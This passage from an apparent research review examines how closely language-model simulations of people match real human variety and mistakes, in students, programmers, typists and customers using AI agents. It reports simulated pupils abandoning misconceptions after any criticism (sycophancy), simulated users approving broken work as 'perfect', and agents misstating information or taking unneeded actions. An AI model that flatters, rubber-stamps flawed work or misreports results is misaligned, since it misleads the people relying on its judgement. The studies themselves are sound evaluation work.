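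*SimBench* adds that the two kinds of training penalise different errors. Training on text prediction heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to something people say. Tuning penalises it for giving answers that are unlikely given the raters' preferences, but hardly penalises it for leaving out a minority answer altogether.

To test this, the researchers compared 13 untuned models with their instruction-tuned versions. They scored how closely each model's answers matched the human distribution, where 100 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than spreading guesses evenly. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agreed, but lowered them on questions where people disagreed most. In a further analysis that separated two opposing effects, tuning added 6.46 points directly, probably because the models followed instructions better, and took away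 1.74 points by narrowing their answers.

Tuning stopped helping once disagreement reached the equivalent of about a 76 to 24 split on a two-option question. Anthropic's split of 86 to 14 shows less disagreement than that, so it falls in the range where tuning helped. But SimBench asked the tuned models to state percentages for a whole group, so this result applies more to forecasting what employees would do than to simulating them one at a time.

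Simulating people one at a time seems to reduce the differences between them further. *Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) had a model choose separately for each of many characters, and found that the choices collapsed onto one answer in 85% of cases. The collapse was most severe when one option was clearly the rational one, as is usual in research on error.

All these characters also share one model. A persona changes a character's behaviour only if the model connects the persona's details with the task. Xiao and colleagues tested this by giving eight models 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, politics and hobbies. When one small model, Qwen3-4B, played the personas, all 1,144 gave the same answer on 17 of 131 moral scenarios. In every model, political ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in moral answers. Increasing the number of personas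 from 50 to 1,100 barely brought the simulated populations closer to the human range on a personality questionnaire.

When an attribute did have an effect, the effect could be far too large. Some personas included an instruction to be high or low on a personality trait. In the models that followed these instructions most faithfully, the high and low groups differed by more than six standard deviations on average. Psychologists consider a difference of two standard deviations huge. A role prompt that describes a careful employee with eight years in accounts might therefore produce someone who refuses everything, while the eight years make no difference. Xiao and colleagues tested mostly small models and none of the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the size of these effects in current models is uncertain.

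### Repairs, and whether they add people or noise

The simplest fix is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose less likely words more often. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. If a simulated employee has a 99% chance of approving a dangerous command at temperature 1, she has about a 91% chance at temperature 2. Refusals rise from 1% to about 9%, which is closer to the human figure. But the change is the same for every employee with the same starting probability, so the simulation still lacks the careful minority. The higher temperature also makes an employee who used to approve 99% of harmless commands refuse about 9% of them.

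In the studies that Wu and colleagues reviewed, variance was too low at temperatures of 0 and 1, and also in one study that tried settings up to 1.2. Raising the temperature didn't help Ahn and colleagues tell people apart either.

Richer biographies help, but not much. Ahn and colleagues measured how much of the variation between people's answers a simulation could account for. With an empty persona, GPT-4.1 accounted for 0.1%. Demographic details raised this to 2.2%, and a full record of each person's earlier survey answers raised it to 4.4%. Because human answers are noisy, the most any simulation could account for is about 61%. A simple statistical model using the same records reached 9%, so the records contained information that GPT-4.1 didn't use. However, the statistical model had the advantage of also learning from other people's answers to the same question, which a team testing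 a new approval prompt wouldn't have.

Adding detail to personas can make simulations worse. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that adding attributes brought personas closer together in the models' internal representations. Simple personas also predicted responses to advertising, emails and social media posts better than detailed, expert-written ones.

Using several models instead of one should prevent a single model's habits from dominating. But Wu and colleagues cite studies in which mixed groups still concentrated on a few strategies, and they give no measured gain in human-like variety. A team that divides 1,000 simulated employees among five models may get five clusters of 200. The differences between clusters would reflect how five companies train their models, and there is no reason for these to resemble the differences between people in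 an accounts department.

Fine-tuning (training a model further on chosen data) has produced the largest measured gain in spread. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had fine-tuned on people's earlier survey answers. Fine-tuning raised the typical spread of its answers from 63% to 93% of the human standard deviation, but made the answers less accurate. The average error in its estimates of the mean answer to each question grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. The model also recovered less of the variation that comes from individuals' reactions to particular questions, with the share falling from 4.3% to 1.7%.

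Other kinds of fine-tuning have mixed results. Centaur, a model tuned on a large collection of psychology experiments, scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 16.6 for general instruction tuning of the same base model, but it kept more of the base model's ability to represent disagreement. Tuning on literary characters made one of Xiao and colleagues' models much narrower. Its personas came near 47% of the human participants' answer patterns before tuning, but only 16% afterwards. Krabbe and Shi (2026), in *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?*, tuned two small models on forum posts and dialogues labelled by personality type, and found them no better at playing different personalities. This is weak evidence, because the models that judged the dialogues agreed little with one another.

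The team can also work around the problem by asking the model to forecast the whole group's behaviour, though they then have no individual failures to watch. In 96% of tasks in *What Would GPT Click* (2026), a single prompt for the whole population matched real first clicks better than simulating participants one by one. The study attributes this mostly to the poor performance of the individual simulations.

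These results suggest two checks on any repair. The first is to run each simulated employee twice on the same commands, which requires no human data. If Anna's two runs are no more alike than a run of Anna and a run of Ben, the repair has added noise. If they are more alike, the simulated employees do differ from one another, though perhaps not as people do.

Checking whether simulated people differ from one another as real people do requires human answers. Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned GPT-4.1's predictions among participants in the same study. This left the spread of predictions unchanged, but the share of variation in human answers that they explained fell from 4.4% to at most 0.04% across 10,000 shuffles. The original predictions therefore contained some accurate information about individuals, though they captured only a small part of how people differ.

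### When little variety is enough

Wu and colleagues accept that some research questions need little variety among simulated people. They suggest asking whether the question could still be answered if every simulated person were replaced by the population average. The question of whether a market can settle at a stable price might pass this test, but the question of how unequal its traders become would not.

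A simulation of average people can often support a claim that a failure is possible. If the average employee would approve a command that deletes the customer database, a simulation full of average employees can reveal that failure. It will tend to miss failures that only unusual employees cause, so a simulation that reveals no failures is weak evidence that nothing can go wrong. Showing that a failure is possible is also the only use for which added noise helps, because a high temperature or an odd persona may turn up a failure nobody had thought of.

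A simulation that understates how much people differ can still support claims about which design is better if a new design affects everyone in roughly the same way. But suppose that 20% of employees read prompts and 80% skim them, and that the company adds a long description of each command's effects. Readers now refuse 80% of dangerous commands instead of 40%. Skimmers refuse 5% instead of 10%, because the alarming part is further down the screen. Overall, refusals rise from 16% to 20%. A simulation in which everyone skims would show them falling from 10% to 5%, and the company would reject a design that increases refusals among its actual employees.

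A simulation that gets the average person right can still get a rate wrong, because a rate is an average of people's outcomes, and that average can differ from the outcome for an average person. In the attention example, an employee with average attention never misses the dangerous command, but 2.3% of real employees do.

In the same example, spread affects how often two employees miss the same command, but it can also undermine an upper-bound claim even when only one employee checks. Suppose the team wants to show that fewer than 1% of employees miss the command, and runs the 299 trials this requires. If simulated employees miss it 0.08% of the time, there is about an 80% chance that none of them miss it in 299 trials and the claim appears to hold. With real employees, that chance would be about one in a thousand.

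## Reproducing specific mistakes made by students, programmers and typists

Schoolwork, beginners' programs and typing allow a stricter test of simulated people than surveys do. These tasks have right answers, and researchers have large records of the wrong ones, often with their causes. Eedi, an online maths platform, links wrong options in its multiple-choice questions to the misconceptions behind them. Students in one introductory Java course submitted more than 74,000 different faulty programs. Researchers can use these records to check whether a simulated person makes the same mistake as a particular real person, not only whether both are wrong equally often. Tutoring records are especially relevant to safety, because a tutor's feedback and a warning on a screen are both meant to make someone abandon a mistake.

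### The competence paradox

A tutor on Eedi asked a pupil to multiply out 3(*n* − 4). The pupil multiplied only the first term and answered 3*n* − 4. In *HACHIMI-II*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave a large Qwen model the conversation up to the pupil's answer and prompted it in four ways to play the pupil. All four simulated pupils gave the correct answer, 3*n* − 12.

In *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use the term "competence paradox" for the problem of asking a model trained to be broadly capable to act partly ignorant. A model asked to simulate a child who never learned to multiply out brackets can't forget the method, so its knowledge tends to show in its answers. Yuan and colleagues argue that a valid simulated student must apply a misconception wherever it is relevant and keep it throughout a conversation, but otherwise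 perform at the student's assumed level.

Role-playing models are far from reproducing students' specific mistakes. In two sets of tutoring dialogues, Jiang and colleagues found that the models made no error in 82–93% of the turns where the real learner made one. On the science section of Brazil's national secondary-school exam, the weakest third of students answered 22% of questions correctly, while their simulated counterparts answered 78–83% correctly. On a set of third-grade maths problems, however, the models did worse than real pupils, answering about 50% correctly compared with the pupils' 83%. The simulated ability level seems to depend more on the model and the prompt than on the learner.

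Even when a simulated student makes an error, it is rarely the one the real student made. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that prompted models reproduced the student's actual error about 1–3% of the time, and models fine-tuned on real dialogues 5–8% of the time. Jiang and colleagues report 15–17% for role-playing models on dialogues from the same collection. Their looser standard probably explains much of the gap. They count two errors as matching if both involve the same type of knowledge, stage of the solution and mechanism.

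Conversation seems to make the leak worse. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) re-examined moments when a simulated pupil had shown too much knowledge while talking to a teacher. In a subtraction exercise, the same model leaked again 62% of the time when given only the teacher's last question, and 90% of the time when the prompt also contained the earlier conversation. These rates don't measure how common leaks are overall, because the researchers chose moments where one had already happened. But they suggest that a team that checks its simulated employee with isolated questions will underestimate how much she knows in the middle of a session.

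### Telling the model which mistake to make

Models do much better when the prompt states the misconception. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin and Bauer, 2026) tested 13 models on 60 questions about what short Python programs do. Claude Fable 5 wrote the questions from a catalogue of 30 known misconceptions. One is the belief that Python always evaluates both sides of an "and", when it actually stops if the first side is false. When told to answer as someone with the stated misconception, six models from Anthropic and OpenAI chose the answer that follows from it on 85–97% of questions.

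Some models specialised for programming had more trouble following misconceptions. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen coding model gave the correct answer on 53% of questions, compared with 12% for a general Qwen model of the same size. In its written reasoning, the coding model started from the misconception, then abandoned it and solved the problem. Yeltekin and Bauer attribute this to training on large amounts of correct code, but among the smallest Qwen models, the coding model followed the misconception more often than the general one.

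No students answered these questions, so the study shows that models can work out which answers follow from a stated misconception, but not that students who hold it would give those answers.

Models do much worse when they have to infer a student's mistake from their work. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, gave models a flawed solution to a maths problem without its final answer, and told them to continue it without correcting anything. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the student's wrong answer 22% of the time and the correct answer 70% of the time. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better, reaching the student's answer 40% of the time and the correct one 34%. Yeltekin and Bauer's models were newer, which may explain part of the difference in results, but being told the misconception probably helped them more.

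Ikram and colleagues also describe how a model that has to explain a given wrong answer can add an arbitrary step to reach it. In one problem, Julia buys a package of spoons, her husband adds five, she uses three, and twelve are left. The package held 10, but the student answered 4. Asked for the student's reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly worked out 10, then subtracted 6 for no good reason to get 4. A model simulating an employee's account of a known accident could likewise reason soundly and then add an arbitrary last step.

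When a safety team states a mistake in the role prompt, it learns nothing new from seeing the simulated employee make that mistake. For example, if the prompt says that she believes setup scripts are always harmless, she will approve a setup script. The simulation may still help the team find less obvious situations in which the same belief causes harm.

Jiang and colleagues avoid this by having the model predict the mistake. They ask it, in the third person, what the learner knows and where the learner will go wrong, and then have it write an answer that fits the prediction. The model's knowledge of the correct method now helps it judge where the learner will depart from that method. By the looser standard above, this approach reproduced 32% and 57% of real errors in the two sets of dialogues, compared with at most 17% and 11% for role-playing. It also gives the team an individual failure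 to examine, which a forecast for a whole group does not.

The method also produces many errors the learner did not make. Its scores on the second set of dialogues imply that only about a quarter of its errors matched the real ones. Jiang and colleagues also gave the method the real conversation up to each prediction, so we don't know how accurately it would simulate a student over a whole session built on its own answers.

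### Faulty programs that look right

Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, compared simulated errors with those in the Java submissions mentioned above, which covered 37 problems. They kept only submissions that ran but gave wrong results. Five models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then wrote programs with exactly one logical error each for the same problems.

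The researchers measured the distance between two programs by counting the edits needed to turn the structure of one into that of the other. They used the average distance between a model's own programs to measure how varied its errors were, and the distance from each simulated program to the most similar student program to measure how well the simulated errors matched real ones.

Gemini's programs were the most varied, at up to 73 edits apart, but they were 57–87 edits from the nearest student program, depending on the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best balance, with programs 47–63 edits apart and only 16–25 edits from the nearest student program. GPT-5's programs were 81–101 edits from the nearest student program. Realism therefore depended heavily on the model, and more varied programs were not necessarily closer to students' code. *KASER* (2026) treats variety and realism as separate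 goals. It trains a simulator on real student code, with one reward for matching students' errors and another for variety.

The match measure starts from the simulated programs, so it doesn't penalize a model for missing student errors. A model that wrote one common student error over and over would score very well, even if it missed every other error in the class. A safety team would usually care more about the errors the model missed.

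The researchers classed problems with more submissions as harder. On harder problems, simulated errors were more varied but less like students' errors. Longer programs could explain part of this, since they leave more room for edits. But the hardest third of problems also had over three times as many student submissions as the easiest third, which should have made a close match easier to find. If the result holds for other tasks, simulations will be least accurate on the difficult tasks where people most need help.

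Two of the researchers also judged 401 programs without knowing who had written them. They took 84% of the simulated programs for student work, but the study doesn't report how often they recognised real student work, and judges who labelled almost everything "student" would get a similar figure. They also rated the simulated errors as more plausible than the real ones, at 4.27 against 3.78 on a five-point scale.

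Wrong conditions and boundary errors, such as a loop that runs once too often, made up 68% of simulated errors but only 37% of real ones. Another 28% of real errors, compared with 7% of simulated ones, fitted none of the researchers' named categories, often because the student had chosen the wrong approach or made several errors at once. The instruction to include exactly one error must account for some of this difference, but this is still a clear case of experts preferring simulated errors to real ones because they are tidier.

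### Giving up a mistake at any hint

A simulated student who makes the right mistake may still abandon it too easily. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested this on seven models. One of their examples is a pupil who subtracts 25 from 82 and gets 63, because in each column the pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger. The model plays a pupil who has given such an answer, and then receives one of three kinds of feedback:

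- Targeted feedback addresses the pupil's actual misconception, here by explaining how to borrow from the tens.
- Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception from the same area of maths.
- Generic feedback says only that the answer is wrong.

The researchers expect a pupil with a real misconception to find the right answer mainly after targeted feedback. They measure this with the Selective Flip Score:

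SFS = *F*_T − ½(*F*_M + *F*_G)

Here *F*_T, *F*_M and *F*_G are the shares of cases in which the simulated pupil switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A score of 1 means that only targeted feedback works, and a score of 0 means that it works no better than the average of the other two. For Llama 3.3 70B on arithmetic problems, the score is 0.91 − ½(0.89 + 0.73) = 0.10. Several other models scored even lower on the same problems:

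| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Even Llama 70B's score of 0.10 overstates how much the content of the feedback mattered. The score equals (*F*_T − *F*_M) + ½(*F*_M − *F*_G), which here is 0.02 + 0.08. Only the 0.02 comes from the feedback addressing the right misconception; the 0.08 comes from detailed feedback working better than a bare "wrong".

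The near-zero scores show what these models are doing only when combined with their very high correction rates, because a pupil who never changes an answer would also score zero. Feedback about the wrong misconception doesn't contain what the pupil is missing, so a model that still reaches the right answer 94% of the time must be using its own knowledge. It treats any criticism as a cue to solve the problem again. In one case, a Qwen model that had received misaligned feedback justified its correction with a rule about absolute values that appeared only in the targeted feedback.

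Asking the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant, or having them first explain their wrong answer, made little difference. Several models gave coherent explanations based on the right misconception, then dropped it as soon as they received the feedback.

One reason for caution is that the prompt gave the model the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, which the model had to infer. Another is that Do and colleagues didn't measure the three rates in real pupils, some of whom would surely find their error after being told only that their answer was wrong. A realistic score could therefore be well below 1, though pupils with a real misconception seem very unlikely to correct themselves 93% of the time with so little feedback.

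### Training students to be selective

Further training can raise the score considerably. Do and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on examples of selective pupils, which raised the score by between 0.09 and 0.56. Models trained on one set of problems also became more selective on the other, so they had learned more than a list of answers.

But GPT-4o-mini wrote these examples, following the researchers' rule that a pupil should correct the answer after targeted feedback and otherwise keep it, object or be confused. It then checked the examples and discarded those that broke the rule. The training therefore taught the models how the researchers think a pupil should respond. Finding out whether real pupils respond this way would require giving them the same three kinds of feedback.

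In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead train on records of real people. They first train a small model on the pooled records of many learners, then specialise a copy for each of 60 individuals: 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 maths students. The pooled training is necessary because most individuals leave few records; the median English learner wrote three essays.

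The specialised models were better than a prompted GPT-5.4 at reproducing what each person did. In chess, they predicted the player's actual move 51% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 and 45% for Maia2, a model built to predict human chess moves. The advantage was much smaller in maths, where they chose the student's answer 64% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-5.4. This is still good evidence that training on real records can teach a model people's particular mistakes, which role prompts mostly fail to do.

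The results for correction are harder to interpret. Yang and colleagues measure how often a simulated student reaches the right answer after relevant guidance, and in chess their models did so 91% of the time, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. This measure is *F*_T alone, so a simulated student who recovers after any hint, relevant or not, would score very well. In chess and maths, a language model also wrote the guidance, and the target was the correct answer, whether or not the real person would have found it. A simulated student with a higher score is therefore easier to teach but not necessarily more realistic.

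Yang and colleagues wanted teachable simulated students for training AI tutors. Chess players rated the resulting tutor above one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. But the higher-rated tutor's reward also included separate scores for teaching style and for describing the board accurately, which the other tutor's reward lacked. These scores may have contributed as much to the better ratings as the simulated student did.

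### A typist with eyes, fingers and memory

Shi and colleagues avoid the competence paradox altogether, because their simulated typist isn't a language model and has no hidden knowledge of what is on the screen. It has to look. It produces slips, lapses and mistakes through separate mechanisms:

- Slips come from movement. The faster the finger moves, the more widely its landing points scatter, and the more likely it is to tap a key twice by accident.
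- Lapses come from memory. The chance of forgetting to type a character is 1 − e^(−*kt*), where *t* is the time since the typist last checked the text and *k* measures forgetfulness. If the chance is 2% after one second, it is about 10% after five.
- Mistakes come from vision. The typist can read a typo and take it for correct text, which becomes less likely the longer it spends proofreading.

A controller trained by trial and error chooses where to look and when to correct, trading speed against accuracy. This tradeoff explains why errors vary with conditions. A typist who hurries makes more slips, and one who rarely checks the text leaves more typos in it.

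The researchers fitted the model to different groups of people. Among older typists, who could not make corrections in this test, omissions were the most common error, at 10.8% for people and 10.1% for the model. But these typists also typed extra characters at a rate of 4.6%, compared with only 0.5% for the model. The model also produced too few extra characters for people with Parkinson's disease (2.8% against 6.6%), which the researchers could trace to these users double-tapping far more often than the model assumes. It is much harder to tell which part of a language model to change when a simulated pupil fails to make a mistake.

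Even this model makes too many immediate corrections. It averaged 1.47, compared with 0.40 for Finnish typists who were free to fix errors.

Building such a model requires a good theory of the task and detailed human measurements. Researchers have both for typing, but not for deciding whether a shell command is dangerous. A team could combine the two approaches by using a separate attention model to determine whether the simulated employee reads a prompt, and the language model only to simulate how she interprets it. The team would need human data to calibrate the attention model, but the employee could then no longer react to warnings she hadn't read.

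### Testing warnings on people who always recover

These results are a problem for anyone who tests warnings on simulated operators. Suppose an employee is about to approve a command that deletes the customer database, and the team tests three warnings: one that the command deletes customer records, one about an unrelated network risk, and one that reads only "Are you sure?" If simulated employees respond to warnings as GPT-OSS 120B responded to feedback, the three warnings will prevent 96%, 94% and 93% of the errors. The team would conclude that all three work and might choose the shortest, although real employees might ignore it.

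The distortion grows when a system gives people several chances to notice an error. If real operators recover half the time at each chance, an error survives three independent chances 12.5% of the time. If simulated operators recover 93% of the time, it survives only about 0.03% of the time, so the simulation understates the rate of uncorrected errors by a factor of more than 300. The problem also occurs outside classrooms, since simulated control-room crews tend to correct themselves too early.

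A team can check whether simulated employees respond to what a warning says, without any human data, by including an irrelevant warning as a placebo. If the placebo works about as well as the real warning, and both work nearly every time, the simulated employees are probably reacting to the presence of a warning and not to its content. Their results then can't support a claim that one warning is better than another.

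The team should look at the response rates for relevant and irrelevant warnings, as well as the difference between them. Anthropic's testers refused only 14% of dangerous commands, and people who click through everything might ignore both kinds of warning. Their Selective Flip Score would then be near zero, like that of a simulated employee who stops at every warning.

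## Simulated and real users working with the same AI agent

Researchers can test simulated users directly by having a simulated user and a real person each complete the same task with the same AI agent. Any consistent difference in the results must come from the user. This tests a whole conversation, in which one careless reply can send the agent off course for the next ten messages.

Much of this work uses τ-bench, a customer-service test for AI agents. The agent can look up and change records in the database of a shop or an airline, and it must follow the company's rules. A language model normally plays the customer, following written instructions. One customer, for example, wants to exchange a keyboard and a thermostat, or just the thermostat if the shop has no keyboard of the right type. The agent succeeds if the database ends up in exactly the right state and the agent's messages contain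 the information the customer needed. A customer's mistake can therefore make the agent fail. If the customer forgets the condition about the keyboard, the agent may carry out the requested exchange correctly and still score zero.

### How simulated customers behave

The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) summarises a comparison of 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks, which is all of τ-bench. GPT-5.2 was the agent throughout. The researchers scored each simulator on their User-Sim Index, the average of six scores from 0 to 100:

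| Part of the index | What it compares | People | Best simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information pattern | How much detail the customer gives, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Doubts, questions and pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Error reaction | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
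| Ratings | Answers to a survey about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Success | How often the agent completes the task | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Index | Average | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The scores for people compare participants with one another, and are below 100 because people differ. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator, and the worst scored 46.9.

Simulated customers tend to give too much information too early. In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human participant typed only a name and postcode, got an error, tried a user ID, and later could not say which order it was. That conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the customer, answered the same questions in full sentences and finished in three turns.

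The study also concludes that simulators lack realistic ambiguity. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, twice the human rate, but it hedged about requests that its instructions made clear, whereas the participant with the air purifier really didn't know which order to name.

Simulated customers push back less than real ones when the agent makes a mistake. In an airline task, the agent brought up a booking for the wrong trip. The human participant answered "No" and then "Wrong reservation" twice. GPT-4o, simulating the customer, apologised, asked for help finding the right booking, and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong booking.

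The index measures this last difference poorly. The researchers counted frustrated and accusing words across all of a customer's messages, without checking whether the agent had just made an error. A simulated customer who complained at random could therefore score well on error reaction.

These habits make the agent's job easier. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. A team that relied on that simulator would estimate a failure rate of 22.2% instead of 36.4%, which is too low by almost two-fifths.

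A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulator is more realistic, though, because a simulated customer who loses track of the task also makes the agent fail. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* describes models trained on real users' messages that lower an assistant's apparent performance, and attributes the drop to their realism. In the User-Sim study, all four specialised simulators also produced lower success rates than human users did, but the researchers attribute this to the simulators' weak grasp of complicated instructions.

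Prompting the model to behave more like a human user had mixed results. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express doubt, push back and show frustration after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%. But expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This test used one prompt and one model, so a better prompt may exist, but a team would need human conversations to identify it.

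### Who causes the failures

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compares where an agent fails with simulated users and with real ones. The researchers first ran every τ-bench shopping task five times, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer. They then chose 18 tasks, three for each possible number of successes from zero to five. People recruited in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each completed four of these tasks, again with GPT-4o as the agent.

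The agent never succeeded on the hardest tasks with simulated customers, but it succeeded on 30.8% of them with American participants. On tasks where it succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers, it succeeded only 39.0% of the time with the participants. The simulation therefore underestimated the agent's success on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones.

Part of the result for hard tasks is probably due to chance. If the agent's true success rate on a task with simulated customers is 20%, it will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Some tasks therefore likely fell into the lowest level by bad luck, and would have looked easier with a second batch of simulated customers too. This explanation is weaker for the moderate tasks, which the researchers didn't select for an extreme result.

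To summarise these gaps, Seshadri and colleagues use an average calibration error:

error = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|

Here *hᵢ* and *sᵢ* are the success rates with human and simulated users at level *i*, and *wᵢ* is the share of human conversations at that level. For American participants as a whole, the error was 15.1 percentage points.

A safety team that checks only the overall average can miss such errors. White participants who mostly spoke Standard American English succeeded 50.6% of the time, close to the simulated average of 50%, but the calibration error for this group was 11.7 points. The averages were close because overestimates at some levels cancelled underestimates at others.

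Black participants who mostly spoke African American Vernacular English succeeded only 39.4% of the time, and their calibration error was 20.3 points. The difference in success remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 members. Because the researchers recruited by race and dialect together, they can't tell whether dialect itself caused the difference. An agent tested only on simulated customers could look equally safe for everyone while failing some groups far more often.

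The country comparison covered only people aged 18 to 34. Calibration errors were 18.9 points in India, 17.6 in Nigeria and 15.6 in Kenya, compared with 13.0 for young speakers of Standard American English and 18.9 for young speakers of African American Vernacular English. These differences are less certain because each group is small. About 40 people completing four tasks each gives roughly 27 conversations per level, and at that size even a perfect simulation would show an error of about 8 points by chance.

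For safety, the most useful result is the breakdown of blame. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with real ones, matched on task difficulty, and judged who had caused each failure:

| Who caused the failure | Real users | Simulated users |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 24.5% | 48.9% |
| The user alone | 62.2% | 40.0% |
| Agent and user together | 11.1% | 2.2% |
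| Something else | 2.2% | 8.9% |

Real users caused or helped to cause 73% of the failures in their conversations, compared with 42% for simulated users. Seshadri and colleagues attribute the difference to the ambiguity, misunderstandings and partial compliance that people bring to a conversation. The samples are small, and the 22-percentage-point difference in failures caused by the user alone has a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 42. The researchers also judged the causes of failure themselves, and they don't say whether they knew which conversations were simulated.

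These are shares of failures, so they don't measure how often users err. If the shares held for all conversations, user error alone would have caused about 34% of conversations with American participants to fail (62.2% of the 54.8% that failed) and 20% of simulated ones. This rough estimate suggests that a simulation can come close to the overall failure rate while missing much of the human error in it. A team would then focus on the agent's mistakes when the larger problem was that customers misread their own instructions or the agent's questions.

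The agent's error rates also differed. It left out or misstated information in 31.4% of simulated conversations, compared with 12.2–23.6% across the human groups. It took unneeded actions in only 5.6% of simulated conversations, compared with 7.6–13.3% across the human groups. Unneeded actions are usually more worrying than missing or incorrect information, since changing the wrong order does more damage than omitting a price.

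The agent's success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 shopping tasks, the same agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Prompts meant to make the simulated customers more realistic reduced calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Giving the customers Indian names and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased the error there by 8.6 points.

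### Users that simulators leave out

A simulator can produce individually believable users and still leave out whole kinds of user. To look for these gaps, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, took 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals with an AI assistant. A language model then described how each user made requests, responded, gave background and phrased things. The researchers grouped the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour and compared how real and simulated users were spread across them.

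They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Two sets of real users differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. On coding, the closest simulator was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which differed from real users by 0.246. On writing, the closest was UserLM-8b, at 0.411, even though its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

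Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely reproduced terse, businesslike or commanding users. It added friendliness, thanks and formal pleasantries that real users seldom offered. Terse users matter for safety because the agent has to guess what their short messages leave out.

Part of the measured difference between simulated and real users may come from the assistants they talked to. The simulators all talked to a recent Qwen model, while the real users had talked to older assistants, and people respond differently to different answers. The comparison of real users with one another doesn't correct for this.

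The proposed remedy is to mix simulators that behave differently, choosing one at random for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence from real users on coding from 0.246 to 0.226. The divergence between real users is 0.028, so this closed about 9% of the gap. On writing, the same pair closed less than 2%. Mixing similar simulators didn't help, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to a Gemma model made the result worse than the Gemma model alone. The remedy is easy to apply and seems worth using, but it leaves most of the gap between simulated and real users.

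### Simulated users who approve bad work

For the employee who approves commands, the most important behaviour is noticing that something is wrong. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested whether measures of realism can detect a simulated user who fails to notice. They told some simulated users to approve work despite errors or missing requirements, gave others no such instruction, and checked which group scored higher on each measure.

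The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index hardly distinguished careless simulated users from normal ones. When every simulated user in a group was instructed to approve broken work, the index ranked the normal group higher only 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. One measure from VISTA, another evaluation method, ranked the normal group higher 1% of the time, so it almost always gave the careless users the better score. A measure that Zhou and colleagues developed, based on what users do in each message, separated the groups every time. But their measures also failed when half or fewer of the users were careless, which is more likely in a real company.

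Simulated users sometimes approve bad work even when they aren't instructed to. In one replay of a real session, the user wanted a name, description, logo and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the image files. Another delivered only text prompts for generating the images elsewhere and left its workspace empty. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

Simulated users can still be useful for comparing agents, since a comparison can hold even when the absolute rates are wrong. Zhou and colleagues ranked nine agents by the reactions of simulated users and compared the order with one based on real users' reactions. The best of six simulators reached a Kendall correlation of 0.67, which means it put about 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the same order as the real-user ranking and reversed six. The simulator with the highest overall realism score reached only 0.44, or about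 ten reversed pairs. Rankings this accurate are useful for discarding weak agents, but not for choosing between two similar ones. The same language model also labelled the reactions of both real and simulated users, so if it consistently missed some kinds of reaction, both rankings would be affected.

### Do more capable models simulate users better?

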